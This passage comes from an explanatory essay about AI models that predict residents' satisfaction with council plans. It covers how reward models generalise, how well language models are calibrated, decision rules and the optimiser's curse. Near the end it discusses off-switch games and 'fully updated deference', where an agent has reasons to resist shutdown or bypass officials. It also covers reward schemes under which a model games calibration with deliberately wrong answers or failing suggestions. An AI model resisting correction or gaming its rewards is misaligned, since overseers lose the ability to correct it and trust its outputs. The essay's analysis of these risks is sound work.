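| Subjective | Match the preferences of chatbot users, expert raters or GPT-4 | The penalty did not keep falling for models of any size |

A satisfaction predictor has to predict subjective preferences, so the last row is discouraging. Wang and colleagues think style explains part of this result. Early in training, their model relied heavily on length. On a validation set, it correctly judged 82 per cent of pairs in which the longer answer had won, but only 57 per cent when the shorter one had. As training continued, it relied less on length, while some of the subjective tests still rewarded long answers. After the team corrected for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on most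 of the subjective tests, but more training data still didn't help.

The broad training was still a useful starting point. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of the 72-billion-parameter model on about 7,000 expert comparisons, one with the forum training and one without. The forum training raised accuracy on chatbot users' preferences from 64.8 to 66.7 per cent, and at picking correct code from 70.5 to 78.8 per cent. This suggests that a predictor trained on millions of judgements from elsewhere would have a small advantage in learning what a town's passengers like, and a larger one in spotting that two operators can't answer all the calls.

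*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied a harder case, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one. Developers might have to train models this way if plans become too complicated for people to judge. The team trained a small reward model, the teacher, on a dataset's original labels. The teacher then labelled more comparisons, and a larger model, the student, learned from those. The team tested both models on other datasets that were meant to measure the same quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that Llama models judged correctly after training on HelpSteer3, a helpfulness dataset. Guessing would score 50.

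| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher | 74.0 | 53.0 | 63.9 |
| Large student | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| Large student with ANCHOR | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |
| Large model trained on original labels | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |

On HelpSteer3, the ordinary student looks like a success, since it beats its teacher. On Anthropic's comparisons it does little better than guessing. Le and colleagues suspected that training on one dataset had overwritten useful general knowledge. Their remedy, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the original model and penalises the student for moving too far from it:

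$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}}+\lambda D$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}}$ is the usual penalty for disagreeing with the teacher, $D$ is the average squared difference between the two models' internal activations as they read the answers, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that difference. In their tests, $\lambda = 0.0001$ worked best, because larger values made it harder for the student to learn.

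ANCHOR did not always help. When the team trained Qwen models on HelpSteer3, the student with ANCHOR got 56.8 per cent of Anthropic's comparisons right, while its teacher and the ordinary student both got 59.4 per cent. Changing the strength of the penalty, or the layer it applied to, did not fix this.

Better labels would not have helped much either. Across all tests on unfamiliar datasets, students with ANCHOR scored an average of 5.45 points below a large model trained on the unfamiliar dataset. A large model that learned from original labels instead of a weak teacher, but was also tested on datasets it had not trained on, still scored 5.22 points below. Learning from a weak teacher therefore accounted for only 0.23 points of the gap. For the council, this suggests that more careful van records would do little to improve forecasts about libraries, and that developers would need at least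 some library records.

These datasets differ in more than their subjects. HelpSteer3's prompts are on average more than three times as long as Anthropic's, and UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4 instead of people. The study can't show which differences caused the drop. Satisfaction surveys could create a similar problem if one county asks about "value for money" and another about "quality of life".

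A predictor's accuracy in unfamiliar settings also depends on how it is trained. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without building a separate reward model, but developers can still calculate reward scores from the trained model. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) compared these scores with those of ordinary reward models in five unfamiliar settings, and found them 3 per cent less accurate on average and 7 per cent less at worst. Training a separate predictor therefore seems safer.

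### When models write for an unfamiliar audience

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested what models write after preference training, which is less direct evidence about judgement. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and then had them summarise news articles. Another language model compared each summary with one from the original dataset. A Llama model trained with DPO won 89.9 per cent of the comparisons for Reddit posts, but only 58.1 per cent for news. With GRPO, in which the model learns from a reward model's scores for its own attempts, the figures were 62.6 and 58.8 per cent.

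GRPO's drop was much smaller, but the two models did almost equally well on news. GRPO looked more robust mainly because it had done worse on Reddit posts. Someone choosing between predictors for an unfamiliar kind of plan should therefore compare their accuracy on that kind of plan, rather than how much accuracy each one loses.

In another test, researchers gave cooking questions to models trained on answers to engineering questions. The models' win rates hardly changed, partly because the judge tended to count answers as helpful even when they suited engineers better than cooks. For example, when someone asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, one model gave a long explanation involving fat, smoke and oven fires. When the researchers told the judge to penalise such answers, the win rate of a model trained with DPO on engineering fell from 61.5 to 57.6 per cent. Graders of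 a library plan likewise need to know what library users care about.

The researchers also fine-tuned models on safe answers to cybercrime requests. The models then responded safely to only about 40 per cent of prompts about violence. An agent that has learned not to strand patients may still need separate training on other kinds of harm.

Training on examples from the new domain helped considerably, even when a larger model supplied the preferred answers. Such training raised the DPO model's win rate on news from 58.1 to 78.5 per cent, and using a tenth of the examples worked almost as well. But the summaries became much more alike. About 10 per cent followed one template, beginning with words such as "The article discusses", compared with about 0.2 per cent of human-written summaries. Developers who adapt a satisfaction predictor with simulated ratings could similarly improve its average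 forecast while making it worse at predicting the opinions of unusual residents.

### Life satisfaction in 64 countries

A predictor that works in one country may fail in another. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, using World Values Survey responses from 1,000 people in each of 64 countries, collected between 2017 and 2022. They gave four language models a profile of each person that included age, education, income, health, perceived freedom and country, and asked the models to predict the person's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10.

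| Method | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 1.37 |
| GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B | 1.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.80 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku fell between the other language models. The regression had an advantage because it was fitted to 80 per cent of the survey before predicting the rest, while the language models relied on their earlier training. The comparison therefore partly shows how much local data improves predictions. A council in a country without such data couldn't run the regression, but it might find a language model's error of 1.57 acceptable.

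More worryingly, all the methods did worst for people who rated their lives 4 or lower, and this problem was especially severe for the language models. A satisfaction predictor with the same weakness would miss the people a plan hurts most, such as the 80 passengers who would rate the vans 2.

The language models also made countries look too similar. After allowing for people's income, health and other characteristics, the researchers compared life satisfaction in each country with that in the United States. The differences ranged from −2.1 to +1.0 points in people's real answers, but were mostly between −0.5 and +0.5 in the models' predictions, and Llama's were within 0.2 points of zero. People in Mexico, Colombia and Peru were considerably more satisfied than their circumstances would suggest, but the models predicted little difference or a negative one. The models also greatly understated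 how dissatisfied people were in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe.

Some of these mistakes arose because the models gave too little weight to income and perceived freedom, and too much to unemployment and poor health. Three of the four also exaggerated the effect of education. Income makes more difference to life satisfaction in poorer countries, but the models predicted nearly the same effect everywhere. Errors tended to be larger in countries with lower incomes and less internet use, which probably contribute less to the models' training text.

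In a test covering 14 countries, the researchers tried to correct Claude's predictions by telling it that people in sub-Saharan Africa tend to be less satisfied with life than people elsewhere. Its predictions for Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Nigeria and Kenya moved closer to the real answers, although they were still too high. But its predictions also changed for Latin America and other regions that the researchers had not mentioned. A developer who corrects a predictor's forecasts for one group should therefore test it again on the others.

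All four models are old, and the researchers did not fine-tune any of them. Current models are far more capable and may know much more about life in Ethiopia. But Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that newer models were not reliably better at simulating survey respondents, so developers should repeat the test instead of assuming the problem has gone away.

### Extrapolating by similarity

Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested models on unfamiliar subjects by inventing facts. In one scenario, they gave the models fake research papers reporting that people who listen to unicorn voices every day are more satisfied with life and that people who have a dinosaur companion are less satisfied. The models then predicted the life satisfaction of people with habits from the papers and of people with habits whose wording fell between the two, such as hearing messages from mythical beings or keeping an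 ancient dragon as a pet.

The papers reported nothing about dragons, yet the predictions of GPT, Gemma and Llama changed gradually from one end of the range to the other. If the models had learned only what the papers contained, the in-between habits would have made no difference to their predictions. When the researchers swapped which habit was good and which was bad, the pattern reversed. Unrelated fake papers produced no such pattern. Claude's predictions shifted in the same direction, but the shift was not statistically significant.

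The researchers took this as evidence that models rely on the similarity of words instead of understanding. That may be too harsh, because a person who had heard only that dinosaurs make people miserable might also be wary of dragons. The experiment shows that models extrapolate by similarity when they have no better evidence, but not that they would ignore better evidence if they had it. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell found that GPT-4o could reproduce the correlations between people's attitudes on quite different topics. This gives some reason for optimism, because similarity of wording alone would not easily explain it.

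Extrapolating by similarity works if the model finds the same things similar as people do. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, worked out how much this matters for a simple kind of learner. Suppose it knows the scores $y_0$ and $y_1$ of two old plans and has to predict the score of a new one. Let $c_p$ be the similarity between the old plans, $c_g$ the similarity of the new plan to each of them, and $\sigma^2$ the similarity of a plan to itself. The prediction is

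$$\hat y=\frac{c_g(y_0+y_1)}{\sigma^2+c_p}$$

Suppose passengers rated two phone-booking schemes 2 points and 1 point below average, the schemes have a similarity of 0.5 to each other, and $\sigma^2$ is 1. The council now wants library users to reserve books by phone. If residents would find this a similar nuisance, with a similarity of 0.6, the right prediction is 1.2 points below average. A learner that treats libraries and vans as almost unrelated, with a similarity of 0.1, predicts only 0.2 points below. A learner can also make the opposite mistake and predict a low rating for a helpline for lonely residents because it too uses a telephone.

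Wynn and colleagues tested the idea with human judgements of 50 actions. Their learners repeatedly chose among ten of the actions at a time and got feedback on each choice. Learners whose measure of similarity between actions was closer to people's learned faster, chose fewer bad actions and better judged actions they had not tried. The same pattern held for ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness. Developers could run a similar check on a satisfaction predictor by asking residents which plans seem alike and comparing their answers with the model's.

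### Attitudes that change over time

A plan that takes ten years to carry out has to suit the people who will live with it, and their attitudes may differ from those in the training records. Ghenis (2026), in *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, tested whether language models can predict how attitudes change, using the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their opinions since 1972.

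Ghenis gave GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older model, figures for 2010 and asked it to predict the 2024 answers to 16 questions. Its average error was 6.4 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for a forecast of no change. Opinion moved on 15 of the questions, and the model got the direction right on 14. It usually underestimated the change. For example, support for legal cannabis rose from 48 to 68 per cent, while the model predicted 60.

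The model's training text ran until September 2021 and may have included later surveys, so this may not be the successful 14-year forecast it appears to be. Ghenis also reports the 2018 figures for five of the questions. Repeating those figures would have given an average error of 4.6 points, compared with the model's 9.8 on the same questions. The model was therefore probably not just reproducing recent results from its training text, but a recent survey would have been more accurate than the model.

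A second test used GPT-4o, whose training text ended in October 2023. The share of Americans who saw nothing wrong with same-sex relations had risen from 13 per cent in 1990 to 62 per cent in 2021. The model predicted that the rise would continue, reaching 69 per cent in 2024, with a 90 per cent interval of 66 to 72. The share in the 2024 survey was 55 per cent, so a forecast of no change since 2021 would have had half the error.

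Acceptance fell among Democrats, Republicans and independents, and by 10 points among people under 30. A model based on tolerant young people replacing less tolerant old ones would not have predicted this fall.

It is less clear whether attitudes had changed direction. The survey had moved partly online since the pandemic, and people may answer sensitive questions more frankly there. But the polling company Gallup had found a similar fall in 2023, from 71 to 64 per cent. The statistician Allen Downey, in *Backlash of Homophobia?*, doubted that Gallup's figure showed a long-term reversal, partly because such results vary from year to year. Even a temporary fall matters to someone who needs a forecast for a particular year.

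Ghenis's tests cover broad opinions rather than satisfaction with plans, but a model that predicts satisfaction could make the same mistake. Residents might like booking vans through an app more each year for a decade, then turn against it after their travel records leak. Regular surveys would show the change sooner than a model that extended the old trend.

### How to test a predictor on unfamiliar plans

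Developers usually test a model on randomly chosen records kept out of training. This is not enough here, because a random sample would contain van schemes much like those in the training data. They should instead hold out whole groups of records, such as every library plan, every plan from one country, or every plan that started after a certain date.

Some groups are further from the training data than others. Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, separated three tasks for models fine-tuned on the General Social Survey: filling in missing answers, estimating opinion in years when a question wasn't asked, and predicting answers to questions that were never in the survey. A satisfaction predictor needs to be tested in similar steps. Developers might have it forecast satisfaction with a van scheme in a new town, then with a tram, then with a library, to see where it stops being accurate.

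For each group, developers should compare the predictor with the no-change baseline and with a version trained on records from that group. Here is an invented result for library plans, on a ten-point scale:

| Forecast | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| Predictor trained without library records | 0.9 |
| Assumption that satisfaction will not change | 0.8 |
| Predictor trained with library records | 0.7 |

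If the predictor's average error for transport plans is 0.5, a developer who tested it only on those plans would think it worked well. For library plans, the council would do better to assume no change than to use the predictor. The last row shows that library plans are somewhat predictable, so it would be worth collecting library records.

An average over all residents can still hide the failure that Pataranutaporn and colleagues found. Developers should therefore report errors separately for the least satisfied residents and for each country or subject, not only the average.

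The test should also include plans for which the right answer is "I don't know", as Dearnaley suggested. One way to make them is to remove a decisive fact. Suppose that vans please residents whenever a town has enough phone operators and disappoint them whenever it doesn't, and that half the towns have enough. Developers could give the predictor each memo twice, with and without the number of operators. When the number is missing, the right forecast is a 50 per cent chance of success. These would be the average Brier scores of three predictors (lower is better):

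| Predictor | Complete memos | Memos without the number of operators |
|---|---|---|
| Always 90 per cent sure, and right when the memo is complete | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Always gives a 50 per cent chance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90 per cent sure only when the memo is complete | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Testing both versions of each memo distinguishes a predictor that always outputs "I don't know" from one that does so only when it lacks the relevant knowledge.

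Missing facts are easier to recognise than unfamiliar ideas, so the test also needs some strange plans. Developers could borrow from the invented-variable experiment and ask how residents would feel if the council gave each of them a car that laughs. Nobody knows how they would feel, so a confident forecast would be a reason to doubt the predictor's other forecasts.

Developers should hold back at least some groups until the final test. If they adjust the predictor each time it does badly on libraries, libraries are no longer an unfamiliar subject. They also need many groups, because a thousand library plans show only how well the predictor works on libraries. A predictor no better than the baseline, with an even chance of beating it on each subject, would still beat it on at least seven of eight unrelated subjects about 3.5 per cent of the time. With only three subjects, it would beat the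 baseline on all of them 12.5 per cent of the time.

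## Deciding what to do when the prediction is uncertain

A predictor that passes such tests will still be unsure about many plans, and the council has to decide what to do anyway. Dearnaley wanted caution wherever the model is unsure, especially about disasters, but set no thresholds. How much caution makes sense depends partly on what the model is unsure about.

### Doubt about events and doubt about preferences

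Suppose the predictor expects passengers to rate the vans 6 out of 10, the same as the bus. It doesn't know whether callers will get through to the phone desk, or whether older residents will mind booking every trip. If each question is an independent coin toss, these four ratings are equally likely:

| | Residents don't mind booking | Residents mind booking |
|---|---|---|
| Most calls get through | 8 | 7 |
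| Many calls fail | 5 | 4 |

Testing the phone desk would move the forecast for the vans to 7.5 or 4.5, with equal probability. The council would choose the vans if their forecast rose to 7.5 and otherwise choose the bus, which is forecast at 6, for an average of 6.75. A survey about booking would move the vans' forecast only to 6.5 or 5.5, for an average of 6.25. After the phone test, the survey couldn't change the decision, because the vans would beat the bus if calls got through and lose if they didn't, whatever the survey found.

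To do this calculation, an agent has to query the predictor for separate forecasts, such as one for a phone desk that misses one call in twenty and another for a desk that misses one in three.

More data reduces both kinds of doubt, up to a point. Records from other towns show how many calls a desk can handle, though they can't show whether next winter will be hard. Surveys show how residents feel about booking. Watching what residents do helps less, because, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved, the same behaviour fits many preferences.

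Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued that some options can't be compared on a single scale. If so, even a very large survey won't reveal a preference between them. This possibility raises doubt about whether people have a utility function at all, which *The Specification Trap* (2025) distinguishes from doubt about which one they have.

### Small chances of disaster

Imagine that the council is comparing two van schemes. If nothing goes badly wrong, residents will rate plan A 7.2 and plan B 6.9. Plan A has a 0.5 per cent chance of a disaster and plan B a 0.01 per cent chance. The council values a disaster at −1,000, far below the bottom of the rating scale, because a death is much worse than a bad service. The expected values are:

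$$A:\; 0.995\times 7.2-0.005\times 1000\approx 2.2$$

$$B:\; 0.9999\times 6.9-0.0001\times 1000\approx 6.8$$

The choice of −1,000 is arbitrary, but plan B scores higher whenever a disaster is worse than about −54. The probabilities affect the decision more. If the predictor mistakenly put plan A's risk at 0.03 per cent, plan A would score 6.9 and the council would choose it.

It takes a lot of evidence to show that a risk is as low as 0.01 per cent. If each scheme has a chance $p$ of disaster, the chance that $n$ independent schemes all avoid one is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest chance that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record:

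$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Similar schemes, none with a disaster | Upper bound on the risk | Plan B's value at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | −3.2 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 6.3 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 6.8 |

The council would therefore need about 30,000 clean cases to support the figure of 0.01 per cent, and no country is likely to have that many van schemes. The cases must also be similar, because clean records from towns with good call centres are weak evidence about a town with two operators.

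Choosing between plans can take less evidence. If plan A's risk really is 0.5 per cent, about 640 clean cases would be enough to show that plan B is better. About 3,400 would be enough to show that plan B is better than a bus that residents rate 6 and that has no such risk.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used only 500 samples to estimate probabilities of harmful output of around 1 in 10,000. They sampled from an unsafe model, which produces harmful answers more often, then reweighted the answers to match how often the model they were studying would give them. This method doesn't work for a town, because nobody can rerun its history or calculate how likely each possible history was.

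An easier shortcut to borrow is to break a rare event into stages and multiply their conditional probabilities, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) does. A dialysis patient who books three vans a week makes 156 calls a year. If the desk misses one call in fifty, it will miss about three of them. Suppose other towns have recorded 1,500 missed calls from patients, none of which led to a death. The bound on the risk of death is then 0.2 per cent for each missed call and about 0.6 per cent for the year.

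That is too high, but the council now knows what to fix. A separate line for patients that misses one call in 5,000 would lower the bound to about 0.006 per cent a year, and 15,000 automated test calls without a miss would support that miss rate. The estimate covers only this one way for the plan to kill somebody, so the council needs separate estimates for van crashes, breakdowns and other dangers.

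### How well calibrated language models are

A model is calibrated if the things it gives a 10 per cent chance happen about one time in ten. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models were 88 per cent confident in their answers and right 79 per cent of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people are.

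One of the tests resembles the predictor's task. Models guessed the age at which someone would die, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached, and stated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. For a margin of one year, they stated an average chance of 34.2 per cent, but the true figure was 9.6. Across all the margins, models trained to reason before answering stated 53.5 per cent and scored 54.2, whereas ordinary chat models stated 66.5 and scored 52.8. This supports letting a predictor reason in writing before it answers.

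Models can also recognise some questions that they have no way of answering. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. On such questions the models tended to state 25 per cent confidence, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, which is close to the "I have no idea" that Dearnaley wanted. Overall, the two best models had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer's 0.105. Five models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating 25 per cent confidence every time. But the kiosk question is obviously unanswerable, whereas an unfamiliar plan may look ordinary, so a model may not recognise that it can't predict what people would want from it.

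A stronger model did much worse on a harder task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open mathematical problems that it had at least an even chance of solving. It estimated its chance of solving the 87 valid problems at 61.7 per cent on average, but solved nine, or 10.3 per cent. Its ranking was still useful, because it solved four of the 17 problems it had given at least a 75 per cent chance and five of the other 70.

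Part of that gap probably comes from how the model chose the problems, since it was more likely to include a problem if it had underestimated the difficulty. An agent that picks the plans with the best forecasts would similarly tend to pick plans whose forecasts are too optimistic.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited models from six companies on questions that required finding evidence. Of 167 wrong answers in the harder condition, 72 per cent had a stated confidence above 80 per cent. Even a calibrated model makes some confident mistakes, so comparing stated confidence with accuracy is more informative. When OpenAI's model stated at least 90 per cent confidence, its stated confidence averaged about 98 per cent, but it was right about 82 per cent of the time. Anthropic's model was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident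 when the evidence was buried.

### What training does to confidence

Training on human preferences tends to make models overconfident. If 70 out of 100 raters prefer one answer, a calibrated model would give that answer a probability of 70 per cent, but preference training can push the probability towards 100. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, found that this overconfidence extends to multiple-choice questions, where models favour one option whether or not it is right. In the models they tested, confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 14 to 20 percentage points. Further fine-tuning reduced the gap to between 2 and 7 points.

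*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) compared training methods on the same data, starting with a small model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. The model's average gap was 16.3 points at the start. More reinforcement learning reduced it to 13.5, and direct preference optimisation reduced it to 11.7. Supervised fine-tuning, which rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its data, reduced it to 3.4.

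The difference matters for any rule that depends on a threshold. Xie and colleagues let the model look up documents only when its confidence was below a chosen level. With the original model, raising that level from 10 to 90 per cent increased the share of lookups only from 25 to 31 per cent, because nearly all its confidence values were close to 0 or 1. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from 2 to 84 per cent. A council that raised the threshold to make an overconfident agent more careful might likewise see almost no change in what it does.

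Reinforcement learning can improve calibration if the reward includes it. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) gave a model one point for a correct answer and subtracted the Brier score of its stated confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3 points on the kind of question used in training, compared with 37 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and accuracy hardly changed. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the gap was 21 points, compared with 46. A 21-point gap is still far too large for judging the risk of disaster.

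A reward based only on how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy can favour deliberately wrong answers. Suppose a model has a 60 per cent chance of answering a question correctly. If the reward is only the negative Brier score, giving its best answer with 60 per cent confidence earns −0.24 on average, while giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. With Damani and colleagues' extra point for being right, the best answer earns 0.36 on average and the wrong one still earns 0. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out which rewards prevent this trick and found that models do learn it from some of the others.

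A predictor that only judges other people's plans doesn't choose what happens, so it can't improve its accuracy by picking outcomes that are easy to predict. But Dearnaley also wanted it to suggest improvements. If developers rewarded it only for accurate forecasts, it could suggest changes that were certain to fail and correctly predict that they would.

Very small probabilities are a separate difficulty. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that in this kind of training, a model learns only from confidence values it already produces. A model that always answers in whole percentages will never try 0.01 per cent, so rewards can't teach it to give that answer. Developers would first have to show it examples of such answers.

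Correcting forecasts of extreme events may also make forecasts of ordinary ones worse. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) found this trade-off in forecasts of British wind speeds, which is another reason to train on disasters separately.

For ordinary outcomes, the best evidence comes from training on real events. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small model on more than 2,100 settled prediction-market questions, with a reward based on the Brier score. Its calibration improved by 30 to 40 per cent, and it forecast better than the four leading models in the comparison, including Claude Opus 4.5.

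### A rule for deciding

With reasonably calibrated forecasts, an agent could follow a rule like this:

1. **Check for disasters.** Compare the highest plausible risk, rather than the best guess, with a limit that people set in advance. If the risk is too high, revise the plan. If no revision brings it under the limit, drop the plan.
2. **Compare the plan with leaving things as they are.** If the whole range of forecasts is better, proceed. If the whole range is worse, revise the plan or drop it.
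3. **Find the doubt that matters.** If the range includes both better and worse results, work out which missing fact could change the decision.
4. **Collect that fact.** If the doubt is about what will happen, run a small, reversible trial. If it is about what people want, ask them.
5. **Update the forecast and start again.** When more evidence would cost more than it could gain, take the option with the higher expected value and keep a fallback.

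The original van plan had a 2 per cent chance of serious harm, so it fails if the council's limit is 0.1 per cent. Suppose that a separate line for patients and a spare van reduce the highest plausible risk to 0.05 per cent. The plan's forecast score still ranges from 4 to 8, compared with 6 for the bus, so the better choice depends on whether calls get through. A trial to find out would be worth 0.75 points if it always gave the right answer, and 0.45 if it were right four times in five. The council can weigh those 0.45 points against the cost of running vans for two months.

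The bus needs the same disaster check, because dropping a plan is not always safe. Some residents can't reach the bus stop, and one of them may already be missing medical appointments.

### When a trial misleads

A trial in one district could make the phone desk look adequate even if it would be overloaded when the whole town joins. Suppose the district has 80 of the 400 passengers, and 40 of them call during the two busiest hours. At three minutes a call, that is one hour of talking per hour, which two operators can handle easily. With the whole town, the same two operators would face five hours of talking per hour. A fairer trial would give the district one operator for 24 minutes in each hour, its share of the two operators' time. The council could also add districts one at a time and stop if waiting times rise.

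Harm that builds slowly is harder to catch in a trial. After two months, passengers may enjoy being collected at the door and not yet have noticed that they see less of their friends. They may also put off buying a car because the buses are still in the depot, so the trial won't show how many passengers would leave for good. A longer trial helps, but drivers who lose their shifts find other jobs, so after a year the council may be unable to bring back the bus.

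A trial also reveals almost nothing about rare disasters. If the full scheme has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, a two-month trial in a fifth of the town has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of causing one. A trial without a disaster is therefore no reason to relax the first step of the rule.

### Why a machine might want to ask

So far, the agent asks people because someone wrote a rule that makes it ask. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that a machine can have its own reason to ask if it is trying to satisfy people and is unsure what they want. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth $U$ to the person, and being off is worth 0.

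Take an agent that gives the van plan a 70 per cent chance of being worth 1 to the town and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −2. Acting at once is worth 0.7 − 0.6, or 0.1. If officials know what residents want and stop only bad plans, waiting is worth 0.7. The agent gains 0.6 by leaving the officials able to stop it. In general, its gain over the better of the other two options is

$$\Delta=\min\{\mathbb{E}[U\mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\}$$

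The first term is the benefit the agent would lose by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting at once. If the agent is sure whether the plan is good or bad, one term is zero, and so is the gain.

People make mistakes, which weakens the agent's incentive to ask them. If officials give the wrong answer a fraction $e$ of the time, waiting is worth 0.7 − 1.3$e$, and the agent should still ask unless they are wrong more than 46 per cent of the time. An agent that is 99 per cent sure the plan is good should bypass officials who are wrong more than 2 per cent of the time. Bypassing people is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which shouldn't give an off switch to a toddler riding alone. But if the agent is overconfident and the true chance is 70 per cent, it will ignore officials it should trust. Poor calibration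 therefore makes an agent harder to correct as well as less accurate.

The result also depends on what the AI and the person each know. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that an AI with information the person lacks can have a reason to disable the switch, even if the person is perfectly rational. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports Carey's finding that an agent designed to defer may still refuse correction if it starts with mistaken beliefs about people's values or rationality.

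### The machine that has finished learning

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a broader objection, known as the problem of "fully updated deference". A machine that defers only because it is uncertain has no reason to defer once it has learned all it can.

Suppose a council's agent considers only two theories, that residents want shorter waits or that they want lower fares. Many residents actually value the bus because they meet their friends on it. Officials see the agent planning to scrap the bus and try to switch it off. Under the off-switch argument, the agent should let them, since they know something it doesn't. But by its own standards, it does better to keep running, learn from surveys which of its two theories is right, and then act on the answer. No survey can lead it to a theory it never considered. The agent can foresee from the start that surveys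 will settle the question as it understands it, so it has a reason to resist being switched off even while it is still unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had conceded that other sources of information might give an agent such a reason.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of assistance games. Russell replied that the agent in such examples is certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers had given the truth a probability of zero. With better initial beliefs, he argued, it would act cautiously and ask permission while it still had something to learn. If it ended up only slightly wrong and people got 99.9 per cent of what they could have had, he thought they would probably still do far better than on their own.

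Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops exploring when further evidence isn't worth collecting, which can happen long before it is certain. He expected that any learning rule people can now write down would settle on something far from human values. Although nobody would need to switch off a machine with a perfect rule, one with a flawed rule wouldn't let anyone repair the flaw.

The main disagreement is about whether a machine could end up with a wrong picture of human values that no evidence would correct. If it couldn't, Russell's argument holds, and a machine that resisted being switched off after learning everything would be right that people are better off with it running. But Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't rule out such an error, so whether the machine learns the right values depends heavily on the assumptions its designers put in at the start. Uncertainty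 gives the machine a reason to ask people while it is still learning, which may take a long time, but it doesn't protect against wrong assumptions.

A satisfaction predictor could reach the same point after enough surveys. It might forecast a rating of 9 for the AI companion with hardly any doubt, and the five-step rule would then have the agent proceed without asking anyone, even though neighbours had stopped visiting. The council could require human approval for every plan that is hard to reverse, however certain the forecast. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) develops a formal version of this idea, in which deference to people ranks above the task and doesn't depend on how uncertain the agent is.

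## How choosing the top-scoring plan magnifies errors

Under the five-step rule, an agent revises a plan that scores badly and scores it again. It can write thousands of revisions, so in practice it searches for the plan with the highest score. Even if the predictor's errors average out to zero over all plans, the chosen plan's score will usually be too high, because a plan is more likely to be chosen if the predictor overestimates it.

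### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even when the estimates are unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, all of which is error. The expected disappointment falls to 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart and 0.21 when they are 2 apart, according to *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). The original article gave 0.22 and 0.05 because of a mistake in a simulation.

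Now let an agent search through many plans. True values and errors are both normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which makes the top score about 3.5. Half the variation in scores comes from errors, and so does half of the winner's lead. In general, if $\mu$ is the average plan's value, $\sigma_V$ the spread of true values and $\sigma_X$ the spread of errors, a plan with score $s$ is worth on average

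$$\mu+\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}(s-\mu)$$

| Plans searched | Predicted value of the top plan | Its true value, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

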